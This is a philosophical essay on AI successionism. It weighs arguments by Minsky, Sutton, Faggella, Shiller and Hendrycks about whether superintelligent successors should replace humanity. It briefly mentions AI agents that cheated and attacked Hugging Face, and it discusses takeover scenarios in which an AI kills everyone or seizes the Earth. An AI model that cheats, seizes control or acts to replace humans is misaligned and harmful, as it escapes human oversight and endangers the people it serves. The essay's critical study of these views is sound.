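People who say that a superintelligence would be an improved humanity usually think of it as something like our child. Most parents would be pleased if their children turned out cleverer and kinder than they are. If the comparison is fair, we might accept a future without humans much as we accept that our grandchildren will run the world after we die.

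According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), people have been arguing for at least 150 years about what evolving machines would mean for humanity.

### Machines as our children

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) made the idea attractive by starting with repairs that many people would want. He noted that the average human lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum had stayed near 115. Doctors already replace worn-out organs, and he expected them to replace parts of the brain too.

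The limits of memory would give people another reason to continue. Minsky cites experiments in which nobody could learn more than about 2 bits per second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day for a century would remember about 3 billion bits, which is less than a compact disc holds. People would therefore add to their brains and eventually replace every part. They would become machines gradually, with no particular day on which machines replaced them.

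Minsky concluded that it makes little sense to talk about "us" and "them". He preferred the attitude of Hans Moravec (*Mind Children*, 1988), who suggested thinking of future intelligent machines as our offspring. Minsky wrote that robots would inherit the earth, but that "they will be our children".

Halfway through, the argument shifts from repairing an existing person to creating new minds, the mind-children. The woman who receives the gradual repairs keeps her memories and her husband while surgeons replace her parts. For the mind-children, Minsky asks how many we should produce, what they should know and who should decide what they are like. The woman could want the repairs very much and still think that the new minds would not benefit her. Minsky also didn't claim that things would automatically go well. He ended by saying that our job is to make sure that evolution's work does not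 end in "meaningless waste".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, relies more on the history of the universe than on repairs. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He said that humanity has no overall government or consensus about how to run the world, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

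Sutton regards the creation of AI as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Designers can understand an AI and change it deliberately, while animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work. In the abstract of the talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommended embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton's four steps support a prediction, but we would need a separate argument for being proud of the outcome, because an inevitable event can still be bad. Most people think of their own deaths this way. The last step is also less secure than he suggests, since the most intelligent people don't run most countries, although a gap in intelligence as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees would probably matter more.

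Sutton's argument is partly about kinship. He told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as something alien. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he thinks AI merely continues the old attempt to understand human intelligence. But calling something our offspring doesn't make it good. Patel pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that we'd be worried if we learned that the next generation would be Nazis.

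Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over events, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is pretty bad. Patel pointed out that someone living under the tsar might have agreed and still wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting it. Sutton did accept that change should be voluntary, not imposed. He sounded less cautious in a remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that remark, he imagined AIs killing everyone and asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

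### The charge of speciesism

Larry Page's complaint that Elon Musk was a "specieist" reflected a similar view. In a New York Times account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, and the best to win. Hendrycks cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who described Page as believing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if we let digital minds be free, the outcome is almost certain to be good. Musk answered that he was pro-human and liked humanity.

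"Speciesism", a word modelled on "racism", means treating a being's interests as less important only because of its species. The charge has some force. If a machine could suffer as much as a child does, it would be hard to justify tormenting it on the grounds that it ran on silicon. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton similarly argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

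Someone can accept all of this and still object to replacement. Musk would be a speciesist if he let a conscious machine suffer for a trivial human convenience, but not merely because he didn't want machines to kill him. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out his people would have been a racist. He thinks that would be a very strange use of the word.

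Page's view also assumes that the winner of a competition is the best in a sense we should care about. Hendrycks thinks that many of these thinkers confuse evolution with progress and goodness. When ships brought rats to remote islands, the rats outcompeted or ate many of the birds, and few people think the islands are better for it.

### Successionists in 2026

Page's view is now called successionism, and it has a small movement behind it. Successionists think that AI ought to replace humanity, or that it would be good if it did. The journalist Sigal Samuel described them in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), after attending an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us.

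Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he thought we should consider letting it. Faggella interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, and the podcast's description lists how we should "define and create" a worthy successor as one of its hard questions. Because the successor has to be worthy, he isn't committed to welcoming any machine that replaces us. By his own argument, a machine that isn't conscious wouldn't carry the flame.

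Other guests wanted different things. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, although he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on, because people had trained the AIs on human text.

Samuel calls the view highly influential. Her evidence is that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event, as did staff of think tanks that shape US policy. She also notes that well-known technology investors have praised effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This shows some well-placed people are interested, but attendance is weak evidence of belief. One speaker, the former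 congressman Brad Carson, said at the event that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.

Musk himself may have changed sides. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The psychologist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly. They may be right, but a bootloader stays on the computer after it has done its job, and we can't tell from one sentence what Musk expects to happen to humans afterwards.

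In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) thinks the word "successionism" obscures a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who want to become posthuman themselves by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. They reject the idea that independent machines should displace us. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out in this case too, because they would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

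Torres is right that these are different hopes, and that a critic of one should not overlook the other. The prediction that humans would soon die out is less convincing. It assumes that posthumans would care almost nothing about human welfare, but a mind that controlled the solar system and cared about us slightly could leave us the Earth while giving up very little. Torres also counts Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the people who favour human extinction, mainly because he has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Someone can hope for uploads without hoping for human extinction, even if Torres is right that extinction would follow.

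### Five tests for an improved humanity

People describe both Minsky's patient and the AI researcher's text-trained machine as the next version of humanity, though the two are very different. That description could mean five things.

- **Greater ability:** it can do more than we can.
- **Causal descent:** it exists because of us, and we shaped what it is like.
- **Shared values:** it wants many of the same things that we want for their own sake.
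- **Consciousness:** it has experiences, such as pleasure and pain.
- **Continuity with particular lives:** at least some people survive as it, or as part of it, with their memories and attachments.

Here is how four possible superintelligences do on them:

| | Greater ability | Causal descent | Shared values | Consciousness | Continuity with particular lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced person | Yes | Yes | Probably, unless the enhancements change them | Almost certainly | Yes |
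| Upload | Yes | Yes | At first, though they could drift | Disputed, but there is a good case for it | Disputed |
| AI trained on human writing | Yes | Yes, through the writing and the training | Depends on the training | Unknown | No |
| AI of unrelated design | Yes | Only in that we built it | Only if its builders succeed in giving them to it | Unknown | No |

All four pass the test of ability, because we are only considering superintelligences. The test therefore can't separate an improved humanity from anything else that is very powerful. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, but nobody thinks it is an improved version of him. Greater ability can even make things worse. A burglar who learns to pick better locks is more capable, but his neighbours wouldn't say he had improved. If ability were enough, a machine that killed everyone in order to count sand would be an improved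 humanity, and its skill at killing would be part of the reason.

It matters somewhat that a superintelligence would descend from us. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly by helping to ensure that human-like lives continue after we die. That is reasonable to want, but much of the appeal depends on those lives being human-like. Few people find meaning in merely having made something that will outlast us, such as plastic waste.

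The researcher at the symposium thought the human spirit would survive if AI learned from human text. An AI trained on our writing does inherit more from us than an AI that counts grains of sand, and Mazeika and colleagues suspected that large models develop similar preferences because they are trained on similar text. But that text contains cruelty as well as kindness, and the fine-tuning experiments showed that a little training can change which of the two a model produces.

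It's harder to say how much the values need to overlap. Humans disagree with each other, and few of us would want our great-grandchildren to share all of our opinions. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the strongest critics of building superintelligence soon, would call it dystopian for a civilisation to be permanently locked into the values of 21st-century humans. Sutton observes that children always come up with values that seem strange to their parents. But children start with human brains, so even a rebellious daughter usually wants friends and dislikes pain. A machine could differ from us far more than any child has, and the comparison with children gives no reason to expect otherwise.

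Most people who think AIs could be worthy successors, including Faggella, require that they be conscious. Minsky had no patience with philosophers who claimed that machines can't be conscious. He thought their proofs all assumed some magical spark with no detectable properties. Even if he was right, the failure of those proofs doesn't show that a given machine is conscious.

A more positive argument for machine consciousness is that neurons' functions seem to produce our behaviour, so a machine that copied those functions would act as we do, which would give us reason to think it felt as we do. This argument is strongest for an upload, which copies the structure of a brain, and much weaker for a machine that reaches the same answers in another way. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. Consciousness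 may come with any sufficiently intelligent information processing, or with only a small subset of it.

People who want to live usually care about continuity with particular lives, and More had this in mind when he hoped to become something better. In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2010), a posthuman writes to a present human as "a coming phase of you" and compares the change to a crescent moon becoming full. This is a much more personal offer than an assurance that someone else will be happy. Minsky thought that you could not exchange your brain for another and remain the same person, because you would lose the knowledge and processes that make up your identity. If so, building a superior mind in a data centre does not make you superior.

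Uploads are a difficult case. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of them kept running, and deliberately leave the question open. People who think a copy preserves what matters about a person will see uploading as a way to live much longer, while those who disagree will see the emulations as convincing imitations of people who have died.

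People also differ in how much they care about continuity. When Minsky presented his ideas to several groups, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. But people who don't want to live for five hundred years may still very much want to avoid dying soon.

The enhanced person does best on the tests, and many people would happily call her an improved human, but she may not be the superintelligence that ends up in charge. Alexander notes that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any period in which merged humans outperform AIs to be similarly short, and probably over before the technology to merge exists. Chess is only one game, but the analogy makes it risky to defend the improvement claim with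 the example of enhanced people if what people actually build is some other kind of machine.

### How selection could remove what we value

Suppose our successors start out as uploads who pass all five tests. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that they might not stay that way. He said that evolution's good results so far may have been luck, and that even a reliable trend could stop when conditions change. He was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimistic Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, which holds that we can trust evolution to keep producing more complex and valuable forms of life because it has done so in the past.

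Uploads would change conditions a lot, because a person who is software can copy herself in minutes. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads compete for work and find that they do better by replacing parts of their minds with standard modules, such as ones that firms sell for arithmetic or planning. Each module an upload buys makes it more productive, so those who refuse fall behind. Eventually, only an efficient collection of modules might remain, with nobody left to have experiences. The society could contain structures more complex and intelligent than anything alive today, but no being whose welfare mattered.

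In another scenario, future minds are conscious but lack most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humans spend a great deal of time on music, jokes, sport and conversation, which may have spread partly because they showed off people's abilities. Future minds might have easier ways to prove what they can do, such as letting an inspector examine their code. The fittest minds might then be those that did only dull, repetitive work.

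A small difference is enough if copying is fast. Imagine two equally large groups of uploads. One group works all the time, and its population grows by 1 per cent a day. The other spends a tenth of its time on music and friends, and grows by 0.9 per cent a day. After ten years, the workers outnumber the others by

(1.01 / 1.009)^3650 ≈ 37 to 1,

and after twenty years by about 1,400 to 1. The second group hasn't done anything wrong or even shrunk. It has just become irrelevant.

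The example assumes that music and friends don't make anyone more productive, which is false for most humans. Selection might also be unable to remove consciousness. If every mind intelligent enough to outcompete us is conscious, the collection of modules would be too, though nobody knows whether every such mind is. Bostrom thought that strong coordination could prevent the bad outcomes, for example if a single authority stopped the most ruthless minds from multiplying. Page and Sutton more or less ask us to infer that things are getting better because they are getting more complex. Bostrom's argument shows that we can't infer this, but it doesn't show that the future will be empty.

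### From "better than us" to "should replace us"

Suppose instead that everything goes well, and engineers build creatures that are conscious, kind and far happier than we are. That alone wouldn't mean they should replace us, just as a family has no claim to your house merely because they would enjoy it more than you do.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, tries to supply the missing step. He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including the capacity to fall in love and enjoy mathematics, and that leaving out our vices will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and are cruel to each other. He sees no need to pass these traits on.

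The moral part begins with the principle, which many people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if our actions affect who those generations are. For example, it would be wrong to make ourselves slightly richer by causing severe global warming, even though the people who suffered from it wouldn't have existed under a different policy, because different people would have met and had children.

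Shiller argues that it is hard to accept this without also accepting the reverse. If a fairly small sacrifice by us would give later generations much better lives, we ought to make it, even if different people will exist as a result. The objection that harming is worse than failing to help doesn't apply here, because a choice that determines who exists makes no particular future people worse or better off. We can only choose between a population with more well-being and one with less. He adds that most large policies have some bad effects in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if the good effects didn't count against the bad ones.

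The same reasoning applies to a planet with limited land and energy. If artificial creatures could get much more well-being out of those resources than humans can, the generous choice is to make the next generation artificial. Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction.

The replacement he describes could be gentle, with people having fewer children in each generation until humanity died out. Nobody would have to kill anyone or commit suicide, and the last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. He says that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but not that we have a strict duty to do it or that anyone should stop people from having natural children.

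Some obvious objections to Shiller's argument don't work very well. One is that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. Shiller answers that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, even gambling problems and neurotic love lives, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. Another objection is that we should improve humans instead. He replies that it is probably easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair ours, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. A third is that humans are valuable for the sake of variety. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could still keep a token number of humans in small communities.

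Shiller's assumption that we could easily avoid giving our creations bad traits looks less safe. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not meant to cheat. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training can remove many known faults, which partly supports Shiller, but they don't show whether it would remove faults that nobody thought to measure. Because he proposes to hand over the planet permanently, a mistake here would be very serious.

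His argument also requires the sacrifice on our part to be small. He considers the last generation's loneliness, but many people would lose something else. A woman who wanted human grandchildren would never have them, however pleasant her artificial companions were. Shiller thinks that such attachments resemble people's biases in favour of their own sex or race, and that we should try to set them aside. Whether loyalty to one's species is like that is a large question, and we have to answer it before we can apply his principle. If the woman's wish counts, the sacrifice could be large.

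Shiller's appeal to a principle of Julian Savulescu's has a similar problem. Under that principle, parents should have whichever of their possible children would have the best life. Suppose a couple could have a baby, or could remain childless and pay for strangers in another town to have a happier one. The principle doesn't imply that they should prefer the strangers' baby, because it covers only the choice among their own possible children. Shiller therefore needs artificial creatures to be our children in a strong sense. He says it is irrelevant that they are made of silicon, which may be true but doesn't show that they are our children.

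Finally, the new creatures may not need the Earth. If artificial creatures can live happily in space, we could keep the Earth and its tiny share of the Sun's output, and they'd have almost exactly as much energy as if we had died out. This reply won't persuade someone who wants to maximise total happiness. At 25 watts each, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could support about seven million billion digital minds, and such a person would say that eight billion humans shouldn't keep it for themselves. But that view is more demanding than the modest principle Shiller began with.

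Shiller acknowledges that readers could take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He suggests that sceptics might deny that we could create artificial minds or know that we had done so, insist that something about us is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe little to future generations. He finds the last view extreme. The first, as he says, does not answer the moral question, because we might later learn how to make such minds.

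### Which successors to welcome

Alexander originally thought that Page and Musk had irreconcilable values. He then found that he could take either side, depending on which story he had in mind.

In his optimistic story, the AIs are like humans but more intelligent, with hopes and dreams we could recognise. Some of them merge with humans. They settle the galaxy while most ordinary people stay on Earth or gradually die out. The AIs remember us fondly and make art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic story, a machine that isn't conscious kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It does physics only to make better paperclips, and it destroys all records of human history because they contain useful atoms.

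In both stories, we made the machines and they are more capable than we are. The stories differ in whether the machines are conscious and whether they care about anything we care about. If Page imagines the first story and Musk the second, they could agree completely about what is valuable and still argue. Alexander expects the default to fall somewhere between the two. He would also want the AIs to be distinct individuals. He worries that much human art may come from a drive to show off, and that minds without that drive might not make any.

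His stories don't resolve the whole disagreement. He would resist even conscious machines that loved philosophy if they tried to take the Earth by force, for the same reason he would resist an alien fleet. He would be most willing to accept a successor that didn't want to replace us by force. That brings him fairly close to Shiller, who also rules out force, and to Sutton when Sutton says change should be voluntary.

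Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of speciesism more directly. They say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They would like humanity to someday build minds that surpass our own, and they would consider it a betrayal to create machines that feel and dream and then enslave them. Yudkowsky seems to have kept some of the enthusiasm he had on the Extropians list, even though he now thinks that building a superintelligence soon would probably kill everyone.

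They would not welcome just any superintelligence, because most possible minds wouldn't welcome others in return. A mind that wants to fill the universe with one thing has no use for other civilisations, human or alien, and would prevent them from ever existing. Someone who loves variety therefore can't give absolute power to the first mind that comes along. Soares illustrates this with a story about a machine that burns every child on Earth for fuel and then fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so the result is complex, but the shows have no audience and even the machine doesn't enjoy them.

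This seems right as a point about values. You can be very hospitable and still not give your house keys to the first person who knocks. Whether the point applies to the superintelligence that people actually build depends on what goals it would have, and Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than most that those goals would be alien. Thorstad doubts that ordinary mistakes in training would be catastrophic. If he is right, the machine might have decent goals despite such mistakes.

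Their argument also doesn't refute Shiller, because he stipulates that the successors would be conscious, varied and happy. They say that killing everyone would be a grotesque tragedy in its own right, but he doesn't propose to kill anyone. To reject his view, one has to explain why a happier population might not be a better replacement for us.

### Why more welfare might not justify replacement

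Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, attempts this by changing how an agent should add up welfare. A utilitarian counts everyone's equally, so two populations with the same total are interchangeable, and a happier population is a better one even if it has no connection to the old one. An egoist counts only his own. Hendrycks thinks that we should count everyone's, but weight each individual's welfare by how closely they are connected to us:

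S = Σ c(i) · w(i),

where w(i) is the well-being of individual i and c(i) is i's connectedness to the person or community doing the evaluating. (This w is a level of well-being, not the weight on human welfare in the earlier calculations.)

To measure connectedness, he treats a community's identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as its laws, languages, friendships and private memories. Everyone who carries a piece gets credit for it, but they have to share the credit:

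c(i) = (1/H) · Σ H(X)/n(X).

The sum covers each piece X that i carries. H(X) is the amount of information in the piece, n(X) is the number of individuals who carry it, and H is the amount of information in the whole pattern. A widow who is the only person who remembers how her husband proposed gets all of the credit for that memory, but only a hundred-millionth of the credit for her language if a hundred million people speak it.

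Hendrycks uses this to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which an enormous population with lives barely worth living has more total happiness than a smaller one with excellent lives. Suppose that N people have well-being of 80 each, and together carry the whole of their community's pattern. Their credits add up to 1, so S is 80. Now add M newcomers with well-being v, who carry only the generic part of the pattern, which makes up a fraction g of the whole. The newcomers take a share of the credit for that part, and the total becomes

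S = 80 + g · M/(N + M) · (v − 80).

If g is one fifth and v is 1, then S falls towards about 64 as the number of newcomers grows. Adding trillions more newcomers barely changes S, because they all share the same credit. So a vast population of barely happy strangers makes things worse from the community's point of view.

Hendrycks works through only the case in which the newcomers are worse off than we are, but Shiller's creatures would be better off. If their well-being is 120, the formula gives a total of about 88 when there are very many of them, so adding them would be good. Replacing humans with them would be very bad, because everything distinctive about the community would disappear and only the generic fifth would remain, for a total of 0.2 × 120, or 24. The replacements would need well-being above 400, five times ours, to make up for the loss.

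Shiller's argument ignores the difference between growth and replacement, which Hendrycks illustrates with updates to an AI. An update that adds abilities and keeps the system's character and memories is growth, while one that wipes them destroys the system and replaces it, even if the new system works better. The comparison suggests that a superintelligence could be an improved humanity only if it carried forward most of what is distinctive about us, and if new minds joined our society gradually, through relationships and shared history, instead of replacing it.

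The theory doesn't rule out replacement altogether. If the newcomers carried nine tenths of the community's pattern, the total after replacement would be 0.9 × 120, or 108, which is more than 80. That may be the right answer for uploads who remember everything we remember. It is more worrying for machines with excellent archives of our letters and photographs, because a machine can know all about how the widow's husband proposed without being the widow. Hendrycks leaves open whether the measure should include all information or only the contents of minds, but he says a living person is the densest carrier of her own pattern, so communities should protect existing people as they are.

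A successionist will probably object that the formula assumes what it needs to prove, because Hendrycks evaluates the future from the point of view of an existing community. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels far more intense pleasure than any human could. Most of us would say no, because the mayor works for Chicago. But Faggella asks what would be best for the universe, and the mayor's duty to Chicago doesn't settle that. Samuel replies in her article that value is always value to someone and that there is no cosmic point of view from which to assign it. If she is right, Faggella's question has no answer. Otherwise, the eigenist has explained why we would mind being replaced but hasn't shown that it would be bad overall.

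The rule about sharing credit also has odd results among humans. Two neighbouring farmers who know the same songs, hold the same beliefs and have nearly the same memories must split the credit for them, while an eccentric with a private language keeps full credit for it. Even if all three are equally happy, each farmer's happiness could count for much less than the eccentric's. The rule also implies that either farmer would matter more if the other died, which is hard to believe.

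## Whether evolved motives can settle what is rational to value

Hendrycks's formula judges the future from the point of view of an existing community, and successionists want to know why anyone should start there. The biology claim has an answer, which is that people have nowhere else to start. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection gave humans a fear of death, a love of their children and an attachment to their own kind.
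2. When humans work out what to aim for, they start from motives like these.
3. A verdict that ignores these motives therefore gives a human no reason to act on it.
4. So humans can rationally reject the verdict that something better should replace them.

The philosopher Sharon Street gives good evidence for most of the first step. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006), she lists judgements that people make across times and cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that someone who treats us well deserves good treatment in return. She argues that a creature with opposite values, which took danger as a reason to do something or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon die out, and its values with it. She thinks our ancestors inherited something more like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks than a finished opinion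 about what is right, and that language and reflection came much later. She calls the details speculation but is fairly confident of the outline.

Attachment to one's own kind is the least well-supported item on the list. Natural selection can favour care for relatives and for partners who reciprocate. But people competed for food and mates mostly with other humans, so it's hard to see how selection could have favoured loyalty to the whole species. That loyalty probably comes more from culture and reflection.

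### Reason and final goals

The second step goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that we cannot work out what to want by reason alone. A man who is asked why he exercises will say he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants that, he will say that illness is painful. If asked why he dislikes pain, he has no further answer and doesn't need one. He learned through reason that exercise leads to health, but his dislike of pain didn't come from reason. More generally, we can use reason to find instrumental goals, but final goals have to come from somewhere else.

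Hume stated the consequence bluntly in *A Treatise of Human Nature* when he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. That preference is a caricature of den Otter's view. In a less famous example, Hume added that it isn't contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger some slight discomfort, which is a caricature of the younger Yudkowsky's view.

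If Hume is right, neither a woman who wants to survive nor a man who is content for machines to replace him has made a mistake of logic. They could still be wrong about the facts. He may be content only because he thinks a machine trained on his letters would be him, and she may be afraid only because she thinks machines hate her. Correcting those beliefs might change what they want. But if they agreed about every fact and still wanted different futures, they couldn't use logic to settle who was wrong.

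In 1999, Yudkowsky accused den Otter of putting his "evolved, hormonal, emotional impulses" above logic and reason. Den Otter had already remarked that Yudkowsky's own motives were very human, since most people seem to want a higher truth or purpose. Yudkowsky admitted that he had started from such motives, but said that once he had a fully logical system of justification, it "blew away the scaffolding". On Hume's view this can't be what happened, because no recommendation follows from logic without a premise about what to aim for. Wanting to serve the true good, if there is one, may be admirable, but like any other aim, it has to come from something other than logic.

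Some people try to get around this with a wager. In an October 2004 mailing-list exchange, Sebastian Hagen said he wanted to serve whatever has objective moral relevance, though he didn't know what that was. He thought he could ignore the possibility that nothing has any, because in that case his actions wouldn't matter morally.

Let p be the probability that there is an objective morality, G what he gains by deferring to it if it exists, and L what he loses by deferring if it doesn't. Deferring is the better bet if

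p·G > (1 − p)·L.

Hagen in effect sets L to zero, as Yudkowsky seemed to in 1998, so deferring is the better choice however small p is. But L is above zero for anyone who would mind losing their friends or their life. For them, if p is one in ten, deferring is better only if G is more than nine times L.

Michael Wilson replied to Hagen that it was confused to expect the structure of the universe to contain a desire for anything. Hagen also complained that a future run for the benefit of minds with human-like pleasures would be less efficient at solving problems. Wilson asked why most of humanity should care if the work just took longer.

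### Reasons that connect with what someone wants

The third step, that a verdict gives us no reason to act if it ignores our motives, needs a theory of what a reason is as well as Hume's point about logic. The British philosopher Bernard Williams supplied one, which Grau (2016) explains and defends in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams thought that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. He counted loyalties, long-term projects and habits of emotional response among those motives, as well as cravings, and thought that deliberation and imagination could change them.

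The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we disapprove of it. He says that on Williams's view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau answers that such parents might come to care if they thought about it properly, in which case they already have a reason.

This answer covers most indifferent parents but perhaps not all of them. If nothing in a father's motives could ever lead him to care about his son, Williams has to say that the father has no reason to care. Many people will find that hard to accept and will prefer to say that the father has a reason he can't see.

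The sand-counting machine is in the same position as that father. If reasons depend on what an agent already wants, the machine has no reason to leave anyone alive. This theory lets humans reject the machine's verdict on them, but it also implies that their pleas give the machine no reason to stop.

Savulescu's theory isn't obviously worse for people who fear replacement. As Grau points out, if some reasons exist regardless of what anyone wants, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Savulescu would have to show that there is a reason to value self-awareness, for example, but no reason to value human beings.

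Even if Williams is right about reasons, the third step claims too much. It concerns verdicts that ignore fear of death, love of children and attachment to one's kind, but people have other motives, such as curiosity, fairness and sympathy for strangers, and a case for replacement can appeal to those. Shiller's argument, for example, starts from the concern that many readers already have for future generations. A reader who shares that concern can't dismiss his argument as ignoring what humans care about, and has to explain why her other motives should outweigh it.

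### Whether evolution discredits our values

A defender of replacement could accept all of this and attack the motives themselves. Yudkowsky made this point with his remark about genetic puppet strings. If we fear death only because fearful animals left more offspring, perhaps we should stop taking the fear so seriously.

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that a belief or value loses its authority because natural selection explains why we hold it. Kahane (2011) sets out the general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*: we believe something about value because we have an intuition that it is true, and evolution explains the intuition, but evolution doesn't track the truth about value, so we aren't justified in the belief.

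A causal explanation of a belief isn't enough to debunk it, because every belief has one. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that can cause self-loathing. This wouldn't refute Marx if he also had good reasons for his views. The explanation has to rule out any process that would lead to the truth, as when someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Debunking is most effective against basic values, where people have no further reasons to give and can only say that something seems right.

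Street uses this kind of reasoning to argue that moral realists have two options, both of which she thinks are bad. They can say that natural selection had nothing to do with the truth about value. In that case, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the course, and most of our judgements are probably wrong. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. Street rejects this on scientific grounds. Parents who fed their children left more descendants than those who didn't, and we can explain that without supposing that any of them had discovered a moral fact.

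Street's argument is against realism, not against love or the fear of death. She thinks we can escape the dilemma by accepting that what is valuable ultimately depends on our own attitudes. On that view, a mother can go on loving her daughter with a clear conscience. The dilemma is a problem for someone like Yudkowsky in 1998, who believed that evolution had distorted human goals but still believed in an objective morality.

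He could reply that he was consistent, because he distrusted human judgement and wanted a superintelligence to find the answer. But he relied on human judgement to decide that there was an answer worth serving and that a greater mind would be a good judge of it. If natural selection has corrupted our sense of what matters, it's not clear why we should trust those two judgements.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, offers realists another reply. He takes a single claim about value and argues that realists can accept one of Street's options if the claim is true and the other if it is false. Either way, he concludes, her dilemma adds nothing to existing worries about how anyone could know such truths. Koon (2021), in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*, reports that Street's argument and a similar one by Richard Joyce drew many objections over the following fifteen years,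 several of them serious, but he thinks a revised version can avoid them.

### An exemption for impartial benevolence

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer are realists who want evolution to discredit only some of our values. They start from a problem that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. It seems rational to pursue your own good, and it also seems rational to pursue everyone's good equally, but the two often conflict.

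They argue that natural selection easily explains why we favour ourselves and our families, but doesn't so easily explain why we accept universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters as much as anyone else's. An ancestor who gave her children's food to strangers would have had fewer surviving children. They conclude that we must have reached this principle by reasoning, as we reached advanced mathematics, so evolutionary explanations undermine the authority of self-interest and partiality but not that of universal benevolence.

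If they are right, Shiller's proposal looks much stronger, because a woman's wish for human grandchildren would be an evolutionary leftover, while the happiness of the artificial creatures would still count in full.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, thinks the exemption fails. Universal benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good but doesn't specify what is good. To specify it, utilitarians rely partly on the conviction that suffering is bad. Natural selection explains that conviction at least as well as it explains love of one's children, since animals that didn't mind burning themselves would have been less likely to survive. An evolutionary explanation that discredits partiality would therefore also discredit the conviction that suffering is bad. If utilitarians can defend that conviction despite its origins, partiality may be defensible too.

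The two cases might differ. Pain seems bad to the person who feels it, even if she has no theory of why. "My daughter matters more than yours" is a comparison, and the other girl's mother will disagree with it. A utilitarian could perhaps use this difference to keep the conviction that pain is bad and reject the one about the daughter, but that argument would depend on what pain is like rather than on how the convictions evolved.

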